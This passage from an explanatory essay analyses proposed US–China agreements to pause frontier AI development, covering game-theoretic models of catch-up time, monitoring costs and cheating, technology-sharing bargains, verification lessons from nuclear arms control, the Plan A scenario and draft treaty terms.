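Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the laggard is four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. For a laggard six months behind, the formula gives 12 months only if about 80% of the laggard's progress came from the leader. By the time it caught up, it would be moving at about a fifth of its earlier speed. In Gan's full model, where better AI also speeds up research, the share of progress that came from the leader is 81%. Nobody has measured this share, and Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's guess about the catch-up time.

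The simple arithmetic in the previous section implied that a leader seven months ahead could delay for 14 months if half the laggard's speed came from the leader. Gan's formula corrects this to a little under ten months, because the laggard can keep learning from what the leader has already done.

Twelve months of safety research would be worth a lot in Gan's simulation. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Gan assumes that this takes the leader 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, again following the AI Futures Project. The risk of catastrophe from either country's AI comes out as follows:

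| What the countries do | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months, the longest it can without losing its lead | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

A joint pause of 12 months is hardly safer than one the leader takes alone. The main benefit of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. But these figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other one. If the laggard also finishes its programme, the risk is 79% even with a joint pause of 24 months.

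A leader could also slow down without stopping. Gan calculates that it could cut the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50% to 0.85% and still finish first. The leader would then take almost four years to finish, the laggard would catch up just as the leader finished, and the risk would fall only to 72%.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

During a joint pause both countries' models stay as they are, but their computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has the same gap to close but more computing power, so it needs less time to catch the leader. Catching up takes 12 months if the programme starts on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

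The other side then has less time to find out, so it needs better monitoring. To work out how much monitoring the two countries would pay for, Gan assumes they have the same stakes. Survival is worth 1 and sole control of the technology is worth 4, and they share control equally unless one breaks away. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After costs, a country gets 2.5 from a pause that holds, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side does not answer in time.

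If the other side discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up with the 1.0 of an open race. A would-be cheat therefore does no better than a country that complies once the chance of discovery reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Suppose that monitoring would expose a cheat *m* times a month on average. The chance of at least one discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when

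*m* = 0.383 / *w*

Monitoring at that rate lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. A pause is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. That rate deters cheating as long as the window is at least 6.9 months. In the example, the window falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause, and from then on at least one country would rather race than accept the monitoring needed to deter cheating.

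| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The model stops applying at month 31.8, because after that the 36-month pause in the example would end before a cheat could catch up. Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable, without making a breakout faster.

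In this model, deterrence makes cheating a bad choice on average, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than three times what either country would pay.

In the second section's worked example, a more dangerous race made the leader readier to accept equal terms, but greater danger can also make an agreement impossible to enforce. To deter cheating, a country must be willing to restart its own programme when it discovers a violation. If racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, it would rather wait, so its threat to restart is not believable and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the model, the threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race easier to survive, and cooperation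 is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The dates are therefore not forecasts. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust because it assumes only that a pause freezes capability while computing power grows. This suggests that an agreement limiting the number of chips as well as their use would slow the shrinking, but Gan does not model one.

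Two other assumptions probably matter more than the exact payoffs. Gan counts the resources that monitoring would use but not the secrets that inspectors would see, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Gan also assumes that overtaking a frozen rival is decisive. In the simulation, a laggard that overtook the leader during the pause would still lose the longer race, because it would have nobody left to learn from. Cheating would therefore help the laggard only if it could use its temporary lead to gain a lasting advantage.

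### Why near equals have less time

Parity made it easier for the superpowers to limit missiles, but in Gan's model it makes an AI agreement harder to keep. A laggard six months behind the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for in the example. If the two countries have equal models, the one that cheats is ahead from the first day, and the other has time to respond only if a small lead is not enough to win.

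| The two countries | Response window at the start | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard six months behind, owing 81% of its progress to the leader | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| Laggard six months behind, owing 41% of its progress to the leader | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Laggard six months behind, with equal computing power and no learning | 4.4 months | Never |
| Equal models, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | Never |
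| Equal models, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 12.4 |
| Equal models, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 months | 22.8 |

If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin even with a laggard that had equal computing power, because the window would need to be only 3.45 months.

The Cold War treaties did not have this problem. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, point out that an extra ship matters less to a navy of a hundred than to a navy of one, and that the same is true of nuclear warheads once each side can destroy the other. If either superpower had secretly dug a hundred extra silos after 1972, the other would have had years to respond and could still have destroyed it in return. Parity therefore barely reduced the superpowers' time to respond, and it let them agree to equal numbers without either accepting inferiority.

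Equal prospects in a race also help sustain cooperation in Gan's model. If the leader would win 60% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the laggard gains less from a pause and is more tempted to cheat, so the last month of cooperation falls from 18.9 to 2.9. If the laggard would win 55%, cooperation lasts until month 25.7. Conditions for an agreement would thus be best when one country is clearly ahead in capability but both have similar prospects in a race. Those conditions rarely occur together, and Gan does not model the link between them.

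Whether a lead leaves room for an agreement depends on the laggard's computing power as well as the length of the lead. If the laggard learned nothing from the leader, an agreement could begin only if the laggard was at least 11.6 months behind with equal computing power, 7.3 months behind with half as much, or 4.9 months behind with a quarter. If it did learn from the leader, all three minimums would be higher. China's average lag of seven months would therefore be too short if it had half of America's computing power, but might be long enough if it had a quarter. Trading American chips for Chinese limits would give Beijing a reason to sign, but would also give Washington less time to respond to a breakout.

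### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager study an unequal bargain, unlike a pause, which would limit both countries equally. The leader keeps developing its technology and shares some of it with a laggard that stays out of the race. Their title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear power and also helps states to use it.

In the model, two states do research until one makes a transformative breakthrough, and neither knows how far away it is. Ordinary discoveries are useful immediately, but research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the leader hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap never changes, and the laggard does no research of its own. If either state breaks the terms, both go back to racing.

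Offering the laggard money often fails. The leader would pull further ahead each year and could stop paying once the laggard was no longer a threat, so a laggard that expects this will refuse. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its side of the deal.

As the second section noted, a laggard that is far enough behind may stay out of the race if ordinary discoveries are worth little. If those discoveries are worth more, it keeps racing however far behind it is. A bargain may then work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager give a numerical example in which the only workable gap is two discoveries, because a laggard one discovery behind prefers to try to win and a leader three or more ahead prefers to keep its discoveries.

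High stakes can make this bargain easier. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm of losing the race from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader had less to fear from a race and would not share at any gap. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no bargain is possible at any gap.

Stafford and Trager also modeled a case in which the laggard could do research without the leader knowing. For some parameter values, the laggard still preferred to comply with the bargain, especially if accidents were likely or severe, since an accident would reveal the secret research. The bargain also held better when the breakthrough was many discoveries away.

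They use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. The superpowers had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology, but other states objected that the draft offered them nothing. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968, only after the superpowers added articles on peaceful nuclear technology. This is good evidence that the offer helped win support for the text, but it does not show that many states would otherwise have built bombs.

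AI fits the conditions less well than nuclear power did. Ordinary AI models already earn a lot of money, and the leading developers expect major breakthroughs within a few years. China would also have to let the United States reach them first. The bargain therefore seems better suited to countries well behind both, which could receive useful models in return for not training frontier models of their own.

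In both models, an agreement requires the laggard to be some distance behind. A close laggard would rather try to win in Stafford and Trager's model, and would leave the leader too little time to respond in Gan's. Their advice on sharing differs because technology that helps the laggard do research would shorten the leader's time to respond in Gan's model, while safety knowledge would not. A leader could therefore share its safety methods at less risk, but they would give the laggard less reason to agree.

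### Which differences from missiles matter

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a leader has no reason to accept monitoring if it expects its advantage to become permanent. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. It would set no caps, but it would make surprises less likely. Daley thinks the two countries might want this if neither expected a small lead to last. Some arms control agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, which an AI race might not provide. Daley therefore calls the comparison with nuclear arms control "methodological, not strategic", meaning that nuclear history can help people design inspections but can't show that the United States and China will want limits.

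The Baruch Plan supports part of this argument. The United States offered international control of atomic energy after its scientific advisers warned that its monopoly would last only a few years. A leader that expected to keep its monopoly for decades would presumably have offered less.

Fast copying weakens the monopoly objection. If a laggard can learn most of what it needs from the leader, the lead will not last, and the leader has a reason to bargain while it is ahead. A leader whose rivals catch up quickly could still gain a lasting monopoly, but only if a lead of a few months were enough to do something irreversible, such as crippling a rival's computer systems, and nobody knows whether it would be. Models of risky races suggest that even the possibility is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win. *Safety Not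 Guaranteed*, which also models rivalry between states, concludes that a close laggard in a very hostile race will use a risky technology before learning to make it safe.

Speed is a stronger objection. The Soviet Union took about five years to match American multiple warheads, whereas Chinese developers usually match American models within a year. A missile force also takes years to build, but a developer can copy a finished model much faster. Daley notes that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Monitoring would have to detect the run while training was under way.

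Civilian uses make AI chips harder to monitor than missile silos, though nuclear inspectors have handled a similar problem. A silo has one purpose, while a single cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that uranium also has civilian and military uses, and that inspectors regularly check how much states hold. The strongest verification systems for each type of nuclear treaty have had no known major failures. An earlier system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

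Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking large training runs would be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation includes developing ways to check chips without exposing what they are computing, and setting up a limited system early that governments can expand. In 2023, Baker thought states would be less willing to pay for this than for nuclear inspections because AI security was a low priority. The two governments have since put AI on the agenda of their leaders' summits.

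Daley is less hopeful, because AI is also improving the analysis of what inspectors collect. Better analysis helps inspectors find cheating, but it also lets them infer more about a country's laboratories from the same records. The inspected country may respond by showing them less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the treaty can then demand more access. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

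The other weakness of the comparison is that computing power is a less stable measure than launchers. A limit on launchers meant much the same in 1977 as in 1972, even though the missiles had changed. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a fixed cap on training would after three years allow models that would have needed 27 times the cap when it was set. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research as well.

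### Plan A and its five-year pause

The most detailed proposal with dates is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They pause development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart it in 2040. The project's *AI 2040* calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", and forecasts superintelligence in 2030 if the two governments do not act.

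During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited clusters. The pause is temporary because a permanent one would probably collapse within years or decades, as *A short summary of AI 2040* explains, and because secret projects become more likely the longer a pause lasts. The world would still benefit from AI during the slowdown, with the economy roughly doubling every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo.

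Gan uses Plan A, which would pause development for 60 months, as a test case. That is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example and almost twice as long as it lasts with cheaper monitoring. If computing power doubled every six months, each country would end the pause with about a thousand times as much as it started with. The comparison is rough, because Gan freezes development at an earlier stage than Plan A does, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering but can't yet outperform experts in every field. AI that matched the best experts would do research faster, so the response window would probably be even shorter. A five-year pause would almost certainly need limits on chips as well as on training.

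### A treaty with no end date

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for smaller runs that use more than 10²². Training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max probably took about 15 times as many operations as the ban would allow, so the treaty would stop Chinese developers as well as American ones. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility.

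The authors accept that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty. They argue that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, half as long as in Gan's model. They also think that if only the two countries made an agreement, the next-closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. Their treaty therefore provides for export controls and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against any country that tries to build superintelligence.

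The draft has no end date. Signatories would hold a review conference every three years and might lift the restrictions once researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Other possible conditions include strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI.

A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters before the notice ran out. The missile treaties imposed no such requirement on a state that withdrew. The clause makes a breakout by withdrawal much harder, but it also gives governments a strong reason not to sign, since a country that left could never regain its original position.

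Scher and colleagues concede that leaving chips in place may make the breakout time too short. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would extend it to a decade or more, but would also end most ordinary uses of AI. They chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring.

### How treaties end, and how an AI treaty might

A treaty can end because it has achieved its purpose or because a member has lost interest in it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined how eight sets of agreements provide for their own end, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None of them lists conditions that would end the whole treaty once its members had met them. They set time limits, provide for extensions, or explain how one state can leave. START I, for example, had a term of 15 years, which its members could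 extend by five years at a time.

Finke thinks an AI treaty also needs conditions for relaxing its limits, because limits that outlasted the danger would deprive its members of large economic benefits. But nobody can yet say what would prove that development was safe, so Finke proposes setting the limits first and the conditions later. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

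Members could also withdraw on four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre took about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started building one. Only about a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. The 12 months in the 2025 draft treaty guard instead against the departing member itself.

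Finke's five-year term is as long as the pause in Plan A, so it has the same problem in Gan's model. A renewable 18-month pause would first come up for renewal just before month 18.9, when cooperation breaks down in Gan's main example, and members could use each renewal to lower the cap or add inspections. But if developers expected a short pause to lapse, they could spend it preparing to race afterwards, and they could time their lobbying against renewal to its end date.
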